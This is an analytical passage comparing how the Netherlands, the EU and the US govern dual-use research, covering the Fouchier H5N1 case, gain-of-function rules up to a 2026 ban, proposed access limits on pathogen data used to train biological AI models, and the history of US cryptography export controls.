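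The court ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. It held that the regulation was mainly meant to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so judges should interpret its exemptions narrowly. It found that showing how a flu strain could adapt to spread between mammals was a practical goal. It also found that the team had made choices that led to entirely new outcomes, so the results were not yet public. The court added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because that would undermine states' duty under UN Security Council Resolution 1540 to stop biological weapons from spreading.

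The judges accepted that licensing could do science some harm by delaying papers or limiting access to findings, but they gave more weight to monitoring sensitive work. Fouchier also complained that no other EU country would have required a licence, but the court dismissed this as hypothetical.

The finding on public domain is hard to fault, but it means the exemption offers working scientists little. Journal papers are expected to report new results, which are by definition not yet public. The exemption therefore protects people who repeat published information, but hardly ever those who publish it first. Enemark adds that even a paper built from known information should not be assumed harmless, because collecting scattered information and explaining it clearly takes time and skill, and the author has done that work for the reader.

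### What makes a goal practical

The finding on basic research is much weaker. Every experiment has an immediate aim, and if that is enough to make research practical, no experiment can be basic. Physicists who cool a gas to near absolute zero, for example, are trying to produce a cold gas. The government's argument about individual phases has this flaw. The words "principally" and "primarily" in the definition point to the main purpose of the whole project.

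A more workable distinction is whether researchers make something to answer a question about nature or because somebody will use it. Only in the second case is the aim practical. On this reading Fouchier has a good case, since his team made the virus to find out whether H5N1 could become airborne among mammals.

The distinction does not settle every case. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier had been inconsistent, calling the work fundamental in the licensing dispute but saying at other times that it aimed to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. The Frascati Manual has a category for such cases, "oriented" basic research, which scientists do because they expect it to help solve practical problems later. The export definition doesn't mention this category.

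The court's best defence is that the study's scientific finding was nearly the same thing as instructions for making an airborne virus. A judge worried about weapons has good reason to consider what a paper enables, whatever its author intended. But this argument rests on the danger of the work, which the EU list had already taken into account by including H5N1. The court in effect counted that danger twice, first to bring the work under control and then to narrow the exemption that might have released it.

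Scientists also describe their aims differently to different audiences. Charatsis observes that researchers adapt their objectives to win funding and governments increasingly favour projects with industrial partners. If a virologist promises vaccines in a grant application, that promise may later be used as evidence against an exemption. Van der Bruggen wondered whether fundamental research still existed in the life sciences, because researchers now think about applications from the start.

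The ruling's reach depended heavily on which pathogens the EU had listed. Fouchier told CIDRAP (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*) that the ruling would not affect his plans to study H7N9 because the EU had not listed it. H7N9, another bird flu virus, had infected 135 people that year and killed 43. For listed pathogens, the ruling could create considerable work. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 manuscripts a year with information about them.

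### An appeal that settled nothing

In mid-2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem ruling without deciding whether the research was basic. Fouchier had received his licence with no conditions and had lost only legal fees, so a judgment could not improve his position. The court said that wanting to settle the law for future cases was not enough. In its view, the government should not have considered his objection and the Haarlem court should not have heard the case.

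This makes the rule difficult to challenge. A scientist who applies for and receives a licence has no case, even if the requirement was wrong. Van der Bruggen thought a future dispute could reach a court if the government refused a licence, or if a scientist sued before applying for one. Either would delay the paper, perhaps for years. A scientist who published without a licence and challenged the rule afterwards would risk prosecution.

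The Dutch government considered its approach vindicated, and told parliament during the 2015–2016 session that researchers must check before publishing whether they need an export licence. It had already turned down the Academy's proposal for a permanent independent commission to advise scientists on dual-use work, because it believed its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

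The litigation also left open whether a Dutch scientist could avoid the licence requirement by publishing in a Dutch journal. Van der Bruggen thought publication within the country, and perhaps within the EU, would formally need no licence. But the regulation counts making technology available electronically to people outside the Union as an export, which seems to cover publication in any journal with an international website.

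### What Brussels tells researchers

The Commission's 2021 guide acknowledges that the definition of basic scientific research is hard to apply because it has stayed the same for many years while research has changed. It warns that a project scientists classify as basic may not meet the legal definition. It offers two indicators to help, but neither is decisive.

One measure the guide uses is the technology readiness level, a nine-point scale that NASA devised to rate how mature a technology is. Level 1 means that scientists have observed the basic principles, and level 9 means that a complete system works in real use. The guide generally treats results from levels 1 and 2 as basic scientific research. Levels 3 and 4 need a case-by-case decision, and nothing above level 4 qualifies.

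The scale is easier to apply to a sensor than to a virus. Fouchier's virus was very far from becoming a vaccine, which suggests a low level. But a laboratory demonstration that it could spread through the air resembles an experimental proof of concept, which is level 3. Officials using the guide would therefore probably have had the same argument they had in Haarlem.

The other indicator is industry funding. A company that pays for research is more likely to want a product, and may ask to review papers or to use the results exclusively for a time. Under the guide, such terms suggest that the work may not be basic, though company-funded research without them can still qualify. This brings the European test a little closer to the American one, but the Commission treats contract terms only as evidence of what the research is for, whereas in American law they can determine by themselves whether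 it qualifies.

Under the guide, technology is in the public domain only if it is already public, and an intention to release it does not count. An unauthorised release of listed technology or software, including open-source code, could break the law. Neither academic freedom nor a funder's open-access rules provide an exception. Other researchers may use the material once it is public, even if the person who first released it should have had a licence.

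The guide gives the example of a researcher who wants an American journal to publish an article containing listed technology for signal analysers. The EU has a general licence for exporting such technology to the United States, but the researcher can't use it because readers in other countries will also be able to see the article. The guide suggests that, before applying for an individual licence, the researcher ask the national authority whether they could change or omit the controlled passages, or restrict access to them.

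These suggestions resemble the NSABB's first recommendation, which failed because nobody had a way to get the missing details to the people who needed them. Enemark had proposed a solution in 2017. Governments would issue a "permit for targeted export" that let a scientist send the full findings to named recipients. They would also share the findings with every member of the Biological Weapons Convention. Enemark conceded that this would probably do less for a scientist's career than publication.

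## The case for a line drawn by possible harm

Enemark's targeted permit would have limited who could read a study because its findings were dangerous, regardless of what the authors hoped to learn or how much they wanted to publish. The third view applies this reasoning to research in general and draws the line according to what somebody could do with the knowledge. American law has followed this view for nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, but with very different powers in each field.

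### Secret from creation

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, is the purest example of a line drawn by possible harm. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy.

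Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, even if no official has marked it, and remains so until the government finds that publishing it would pose no undue risk to national defence. Lawyers call this "born secret". The definition covers even information that the government neither owns nor paid for. In 2001 the Energy Department, which now runs the system, applied the category to parts of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed. How far the Constitution allows this is uncertain, since a 1979 dispute over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb ended before a higher court could rule.

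Read literally, the definition would cover much of nuclear physics. Open science is still possible because the government can release whole subjects at once, as it has done since the 1940s. Energy Department rules adopted in 1997 presumed that basic science, including theoretical and experimental physics, was unclassified. They presumed that detailed weapon designs were classified, along with the properties of materials under the conditions inside a nuclear explosion if the information was useful mainly to weapon designers. A physicist can therefore publish how a metal behaves at ordinary pressures, while the same measurement at the pressures inside a bomb may be secret, even if the purpose and method are the same.

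The system is workable because few people need weapons data for anything but building weapons, and most of those who produce it work for the government. A bomb maker also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and heavily guarded, so the system doesn't rely on secrecy alone. Biology offers none of these advantages. Pathogens occur in nature, thousands of laboratories study them, and someone designing a vaccine may need the same facts as someone trying to defeat it.

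### Self-restraint first

American biologists began to debate the problem seriously after 2001. That year Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even mice vaccinated against mousepox. Later that year, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. In 2002 an American team announced that it had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence.

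In February 2003 a group of journal editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, published a joint statement defending open publication. They accepted that an editor might occasionally conclude that a paper would do more harm than good. In that case, they wrote, the authors should change the paper or the journal should reject it. Following the statement was voluntary.

The National Research Council published the Fink report in 2004, named after the committee's chair, the MIT geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. University biosafety committees, which already examined genetic engineering projects, would review these experiments first. Fink's committee left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also proposed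 a national advisory board, which the government set up in 2004 as the NSABB. In 2005 the board considered a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus and supported its publication.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The first binding policy came in March 2012, in the same week that the NSABB changed its mind about the H5N1 papers. It told federal agencies to search the work they funded for dual-use research of concern, usually shortened to DURC. A project came under review if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and if researchers could expect it to do at least one of seven things:

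- make the agent more harmful;
- weaken immunity to it, or the vaccines against it;
- help it resist treatment or escape detection;
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- change the hosts or tissues it can infect;
- make a population more susceptible to it;
- recreate an agent that had died out.

Officials then judged whether the project met the definition of DURC, and if it did, they agreed on a plan with the researchers to reduce the risk. If no plan could reduce it enough, the agency could classify the work, withdraw the money or ask the researchers to remove details voluntarily. It had no power to forbid publication of an unclassified paper, which kept the policy within Directive 189.

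A second policy, issued in September 2014, gave much of the oversight work to universities. Each covered institution had to appoint a review committee of at least five people and a contact for the government. The duty also applied to research on the 15 agents that was not federally funded, as long as the institution received federal money for life sciences.

### From review to prohibition

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. This is called gain-of-function research because the virus gains an ability it lacked. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that scientists had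 made more transmissible or more virulent and that could spread uncontrollably among people. A departmental panel reviewed proposals involving these pathogens before the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could fund them. The definition was narrow, and only a handful of projects reached the panel.

In May 2024 the government merged the two systems. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern with a much longer list of agents, and Category 2 was research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, which needed a further review by the funding department. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. NIH applied the order that June by ending support for such projects in countries of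 concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspending the others until the new policy was in place, according to a notice quoted on the University of Maine's *research compliance* page.

The 120 days ended in early September 2025. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and supersedes the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies. It keeps the seven effects from 2012 almost word for word, but it bans federal funding for research that seeks or achieves any of them, or runs a substantial risk of doing so, if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". In a statement accompanying the *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called this the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

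The ban no longer relies on a list of agents. It can apply to research on any microorganism or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, and it extends to mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. A reconstruction like the 1918 influenza project could not now receive federal funding if officials thought the consequences serious enough. A separate ban covers life-science research abroad that involves countries, institutions or individuals of concern, and it depends on who does the work.

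The ban took effect before agencies had published guidance on applying it. One passage of the policy gives them 180 days to write the guidance, and another gives them 120. On the shorter timetable, it was due on 17 November 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of scientific societies, counts from the policy's public release instead, which makes the deadline 25 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance, and no agency appears to have published any by early December. Every project that NIH flagged in 2025 stays paused until the agency sets its own requirements, according to its notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Universities have until mid-January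 2027 to set up their review committees.

### How the rules reach a laboratory

All of these biology policies work through federal funding. Before a scientist applies for a federal grant, she must decide whether her project could have one of the seven effects and sign a statement of her conclusion. An official at her university certifies the application. If she concludes that the project could have one of these effects, she and the university's committee write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, she and the committee then write a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiments so that none of them crosses the line. A single federal review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in an emergency or for urgent national security work.

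After the grant arrives, the university's committee checks the plan at least once a year. If an experiment turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report such a result, she and her university can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. The federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists answered "no".

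A line drawn by possible harm reaches research far earlier than an export licence does. The Dutch government intervened over the H5N1 manuscript after the virus existed and the draft had circulated. The American rules are supposed to stop a comparable virus from ever being made, at least in federally funded research. They can also cover accidental discoveries like the mousepox virus, but only after the fact, because the team had no reason to expect its result.

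The rules contain much less about papers, and no official licenses a manuscript. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and the policy suggests that editors consider stricter review for this kind of work. However, the plan attached to a grant can include warning publishers before submission and managing how the team shares information. Universities must also "avoid public release of information compromising national security", a phrase that could cover a great deal.

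Those grant conditions may have a side effect that the policy does not discuss. The policy leaves the export regulations unchanged, so if a plan let an agency hold back part of a manuscript, the results would probably lose their fundamental research exclusion.

### The horsepox paper

A rule that works through grants binds only those who take them. In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had used synthetic DNA to recreate horsepox, a virus that seems to have vanished from nature. Noyce and Evans worked at the University of Alberta in Canada. Lederman ran Tonix, the American drug company that paid for the work and hoped to turn the virus into a safer smallpox vaccine.

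The worry was about smallpox, a close relative of horsepox. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold stocks of the virus. Critics argued that the paper showed others how they might rebuild it, for the sake of a vaccine the world hardly needed. Evans replied that specialists already knew it was possible and that governments had to face the fact. Both sides could be right, since a demonstration can teach experts little and still help or encourage people with less skill.

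The American policy then in force didn't apply because the experiment took place in Canada with private money and because horsepox, unlike smallpox, was not among the 15 listed agents. One of the policy's seven effects, recreating an extinct agent, described the experiment exactly, but it counted only for agents on the list. That left review to the journals, and *PLOS ONE* sent the paper to its own dual-use research committee, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

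The 2026 policy closes one of these gaps. Because it uses no list, recreating horsepox on an American grant would fall under the ban if officials judged the possible consequences serious. Privately funded research remains a gap. A university that takes federal life-science money must now screen all such research on its campus and report relevant privately funded projects once a year, but the policy only encourages it to stop them. A company with no federal money is encouraged to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them may count against it if it later seeks a grant or contract. According to a footnote, stopping the rest would take legislation.

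DNA suppliers are another possible checkpoint. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers' own assurances, but under the new policy a federal standards institute will test the screening systems. The policy came 15 months after its deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It has the same gap as the others, because private customers may still buy from suppliers that do no screening. Some large suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole American market, and bipartisan bills are before both chambers of Congress.

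The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and it binds everyone, regardless of who funds their work. But it depends on a list and governs the physical agents. EBRC (2026), an engineering-biology consortium, notes in a memo that the genetic sequences of many of those agents remain free to download.

### Lists, vague words and waiting

The standard argument against listing agents is that the 2012 list left out horsepox. It also left out the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and any list will omit a pathogen that nobody has made yet. The great advantage of a list is that a scientist can check in a minute whether an agent is on it. Without one, the hard part is wording the rule so that scientists can tell what it covers.

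That wording has worried people who want stricter control as well as people who don't. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American debate, includes views from both sides. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long pressed for tighter oversight, thinks the policy might be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease.

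The definitions partly support the complaint. A study has "the potential" for a bad outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". This excludes results that are technically possible but very unlikely, and leaves open whether anything between unlikely and probable qualifies. The serious consequences that trigger the ban may include an "information hazard", meaning harm from the knowledge itself. The policy is also unclear about benefits. No benefit can justify dangerous research, but under a footnote, reviewers should weigh the possible contribution to medical treatments when they decide what counts as dangerous.

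Defenders can answer that the test of serious consequences serves the same purpose as the old list. A trait that matters in a flu virus may not matter in a microbe that barely infects anyone, and a good reviewer can tell the difference. The policy also promises not to block essential medical products, and the guidance still to come may include examples. But the first results are not encouraging. According to Huxiu, about half of the 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and officials also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a dangerous pathogen. Reviewers who expect to be punished for missing a risky project, but not for stopping a harmless one, will tend to err on the side of stopping.

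The same projects show the harm delay can do. They stopped in 2025 to await a policy that came late, and by December 2026 they were waiting for the guidance. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that shutting down the categories named in the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to pay for safer facilities and better training instead. The government replies that some experiments are not worth doing in any facility. That may be true of a few, such as making a deadly virus airborne, but it does not explain why reviewing everything else should take more than a year.

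Better drafting cannot remove the difficulty behind these complaints. Predicting harm takes scientific judgement about results that don't exist yet, and qualified people disagree even when they have the results, as the NSABB's members did over Fouchier's paper. The nuclear system avoids much of this because its subject is narrow and officials can settle most questions in advance, by topic. They can seldom do that for pathogen research.

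### Data that could train a dangerous model

The 2026 policy does not cover purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country or entity of concern takes part. It does apply once somebody proposes to make a designed agent in a laboratory. Its only provision for AI in biology is a promised group of officials to monitor developments. Some biosecurity researchers want controls to begin earlier, with the data used to train AI models.

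Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect complex organisms such as animals and plants. The higher levels cover laboratory results that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour, and level 4 is for data on variants more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than any known natural strain. For the most sensitive levels, approved scientists would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had been checked could leave. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way.

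The case rests on experiments with two AI models trained on biological sequences. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which works with genomes, left some viral data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When other researchers later gave Evo 2 the missing kind of data, it became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore limits a model, but anyone who can get the data can undo much of the effect. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) notes that third parties can retrain an openly released model on whatever remains online, which is the strongest argument for controlling the data at their source.

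The general idea has fairly broad support. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on access to biological data after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites interviews with 130 people in universities, government and industry, of whom 76% considered the misuse of AI in biology an urgent concern and 74% wanted clearer standards.

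The proposal comes closer to the Atomic Energy Act than any American biosecurity policy so far, because it would restrict some data almost as soon as scientists produced them, before anyone posted them. But it is much narrower and would give legitimate researchers access. It would apply only to new data, so viral sequences already in public databases would stay public. Bloomfield and colleagues also admit that they have not fully tested the assumption behind the levels, that a model needs laboratory data on how viruses behave before it can predict dangerous traits. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. If that approach keeps improving, the levels would need to be revised, and the public sequences would matter more than the new restricted data.

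Excluding data also has drawbacks. The strongest AI systems start from enormous volumes of general data, as the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) observes, so each exclusion may also make a model worse at medicine. Outbreak science depends on speed, too. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay sympathetic to the proposal, asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Vaccine makers began designing their products within days of the release of the virus's genome in January 2020.

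Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak. This exemption helps once everyone agrees that an outbreak qualifies. When Chinese scientists released the COVID-19 genome, the authorities in Wuhan had confirmed about 40 cases, and someone would have had to decide within days whether that was enough to lift the restrictions.

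## The case for freeing ideas and controlling working tools

On the fourth view, the law should license only finished tools and leave information unrestricted, even if somebody might later use it to make something dangerous. The proposed limits on pathogen data would restrict such information. The United States eventually tried the fourth approach with encryption, where the step from idea to tool can be very short. In the late 1970s, officials tried to restrain researchers' papers. By the mid-1990s, they had largely stopped trying and instead required licences for software that did what the papers described.

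### A letter to the engineers

For most of the twentieth century, governments dominated the study of ciphers. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, did most of the work. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key unlocks it, so two strangers can write to each other in secret without first agreeing on a key. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then all at MIT, found a practical way to do this, now known as RSA.

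In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell. He warned that publishing and exporting articles on encryption could breach the ITAR arms rules, which listed cryptographic devices as munitions and covered technical data about them. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that he had written on his own initiative.

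The universities still took the threat seriously. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but told Hellman that the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if a court disagreed, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. The lawyer also advised against letting graduate students speak, since Stanford would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Two students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work. At MIT, Rivest stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for a time on legal advice, as Landau recounts in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. The symposium went ahead, and the government prosecuted nobody.

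### Two secret inventions

Patent law gave the government stronger control. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the Milwaukee campus. In April 1978 the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order at the NSA's request. If he explained the device to anyone but federal agents, he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, no end date and no method of appeal. His university protested, the national press covered the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order that June.

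A second secrecy order went to Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle, who planned to sell a cheap device for scrambling radio conversations. After months of fruitless effort by their lawyers, they took their story to *Science* that September, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The Patent Office withdrew the order in October.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called Davida's secrecy order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. But he had approved Nicolai's himself, because the agency's reviewers disagreed about it and he thought the government should err on the side of national security in doubtful cases. The agency then began requiring a board of senior staff to approve every request for a secrecy order. By 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old, according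 to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

Inman also said that if Davida had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". This was already a version of the line between ideas and tools, since only the patentable device risked an order. But a patent application, like an article, has to explain how the invention works, and the order suppressed that explanation because Davida had attached it to a device.

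### Inman asks for restraint

In October 1978, Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he gave a public speech on the subject. He worried that foreign governments might learn from academic papers that their ciphers were weak and switch to better ones. He also worried that researchers might publish methods like those the United States used in secret, helping other countries to attack American codes.

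NSA director Bobby Inman thought the government had too little power over private cryptography, and indicated that he wanted authority like the kind the Atomic Energy Act gave over nuclear data. In return, he proposed that restrictions cover only a central core of critical information, and that the government have to justify them in court and compensate anyone who lost money. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that an NSA history later described his draft bill as "dead on arrival", because neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted new Pentagon controls.

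The State Department meanwhile tried to clarify its existing rules. In a February 1980 notice, it exempted general mathematics and basic theoretical research but kept control of algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application". An algorithm is a step-by-step method, so the department was still controlling some ideas. It also told researchers that they needed no approval to publish within the United States, but did need it to disclose controlled data to foreigners at a conference. Under this reading, a scientist could publish a new cipher in a journal that foreign libraries bought and still need permission to explain it to a foreign colleague.

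Davida told a congressional hearing the next month that the distinction suited computer science badly. He said that theory and application were often nearly the same in the field, and that the new microprocessors let an engineer turn an abstract procedure into a working machine overnight.

### The voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to look for a compromise. Its nine members included Davida, several mathematicians and computer scientists, and the NSA's general counsel. They had no security clearances, so they could not check the agency's claim that open research might cause harm. They accepted it as a working hypothesis.

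The group rejected compulsory review and in January 1981 approved a two-year voluntary trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. It would return each one promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, explaining them as far as secrecy allowed. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result.

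Davida alone dissented. He feared that a voluntary system would be the first step towards a compulsory one, and repeated that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also cited a 1978 Justice Department opinion that the ITAR's restraints on cryptographic ideas from private scientists were unconstitutional. He advised the NSA to do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

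According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982, thought only two had implications for national security, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau gives a total of 35 and says the NSA suggested "minor changes" to two. In a field that produced fewer than 100 papers a year, either figure suggests that a fair number of authors cooperated. Neither figure is good evidence of whether the review protected any secrets, because an author with an alarming result was free not to submit it.

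The NSA was also dissatisfied. Because journals and the agency reviewed manuscripts at the same time, it feared that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before anyone at the agency had understood it. A committee advising the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the research, attacked the review scheme as unnecessary and unprecedented. The scheme still ran for about ten years. Inman recalled that it eventually collapsed because cryptography had so many uses by then.

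Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement easily. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and a single agency with the expertise to judge their work.

Grants gave the government another way to control research. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, which had been sending cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, told Adleman that it would not fund the cryptographic part of his research. Inman then telephoned to offer NSA money, which Adleman did not want because he feared the agency might classify his results. The Foundation agreed to fund the work that December, but added a clause letting it hold back potentially classifiable findings for up to 60 days. When Rivest's grant came up, MIT objected to the clause and negotiated different wording. In 1982 the Corson panel also proposed a 60-day review, but without any power to block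 a paper.

### Karn's book and Karn's disk

By the early 1990s researchers could publish papers on ciphers with little interference, and the argument had moved to software. The ITAR exempted technical data already in the public domain. But the State Department classed encryption software as a "defense article", the same legal category as military hardware, and under that classification publishing the software did not free it from control. In *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, written for Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit, Cohn, Tien and colleagues (1996) pointed out that the ITAR's definition of software also included algorithms and program designs. This overlap helps explain why the department at first claimed control over Bernstein's paper as well as his code.

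In February 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer at the telecommunications company Qualcomm, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The last part of the book printed the source code for several ciphers, meaning the instructions as programmers write them. The department replied in March that the book was in the public domain and needed no licence.

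Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the code printed in the book. In May the department told him that the disk was a munition. It said the disk was not an exact copy of the printed pages, because each cipher had its own file, which a user could easily turn into a working part of a program. Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed his case in March 1996.

The government had a serious argument for treating a cipher printed in a book differently from the same cipher on a disk. It reasoned that people learn about encryption from the book, while the disk makes a computer encrypt. Somebody who wants to use the printed cipher has to type in hundreds of lines, and one wrong character can stop the program working or make its encryption worthless. Finding and correcting such errors takes some skill. Somebody with the disk can skip that work and use the finished program without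 understanding anything about ciphers.

### Control by function

President Clinton wrote this reasoning into Executive Order 13026 on 15 November 1996. The order moved non-military encryption from the ITAR's munitions list to the EAR. It required control of encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any "informational value".

The Commerce Department's rule followed on 30 December and treated encryption software, including source code, as if it were equipment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) described the rule's effects when it heard Bernstein's challenge. The usual exclusions for published material, fundamental research and teaching no longer applied to encryption software, although they still seemed to apply to encryption technology, such as a written account of how a cipher works. Exporters needed a licence for every country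 except Canada, with exceptions for some products the government had reviewed, including ones with shorter, weaker keys. Posting code on the internet counted as an export unless the person took adequate precautions against foreign downloads.

Printed code remained uncontrolled because the rules distinguished between code in a book and code on a disk, as the EAR still does. The judge called the note that set out this distinction "intriguing if somewhat baffling".

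### PGP goes abroad as a book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years as a suspected arms exporter, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book.

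Publishers could not always get the government to confirm that print publication was allowed. According to *Brief for the Appellee*, a later filing by Bernstein's lawyers Cohn, Tien and colleagues, MIT Press asked whether it could publish an academic book containing cryptographic source code, and officials opened a file, delayed for months and never answered.

In 1997 Zimmermann's company deliberately used the exemption by printing the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages. It used a typeface that scanners could read easily and included check codes to help catch errors. The books left the United States legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned and corrected the pages and released a working international version. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours in total on the work.

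The government was right that turning print into software takes effort. PGP's volunteers put in about six months of full-time work for one person, or roughly ten minutes a page. But they had to do it only once, and afterwards anyone in the world could download the result in minutes. A foreign intelligence service could have paid a few typists to do the same work.

### What the line was good for

The line between ideas and tools had advantages over the other tests. Nobody had to guess at a scientist's purpose, as the Haarlem court did with Ron Fouchier's bird flu study, or predict how much harm a discovery might do. An author generally knows whether her work is in a book or on a disk. The line also gave cryptographers the confidence, lacking since Meyer's letter, that they could publish an article about a cipher.

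Freeing ideas while controlling working tools also fits the Corson panel's distinction between published science and practical know-how. A law that frees a paper about an infrared sensor but controls the sensor and its manufacturing instructions releases little of the know-how needed to build one.

Another defence applied specifically to encryption. The government was perhaps less worried about a determined spy, who could type in code from a book, than about millions of ordinary people using strong encryption because it came with their computers. Most of them would never scan code from a book, so even a small inconvenience could do a lot to limit widespread use. A control on ready-made software serves that purpose better than a control on papers.

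Officials said the rules were meant to keep cryptography from foreign intelligence targets, but those targets would be the people most willing to type a printed program into a computer. The academic response, which Bernstein's lawyers quoted to the appeals court, was "They think terrorists can't type?" The burden fell instead on people who obeyed the law. Bernstein could print his program in a journal but could not post the same lines to an internet discussion group, where other cryptographers would have tested them. The rules could even require a licence to post a program on an American website when anyone could already download it from an Australian one.

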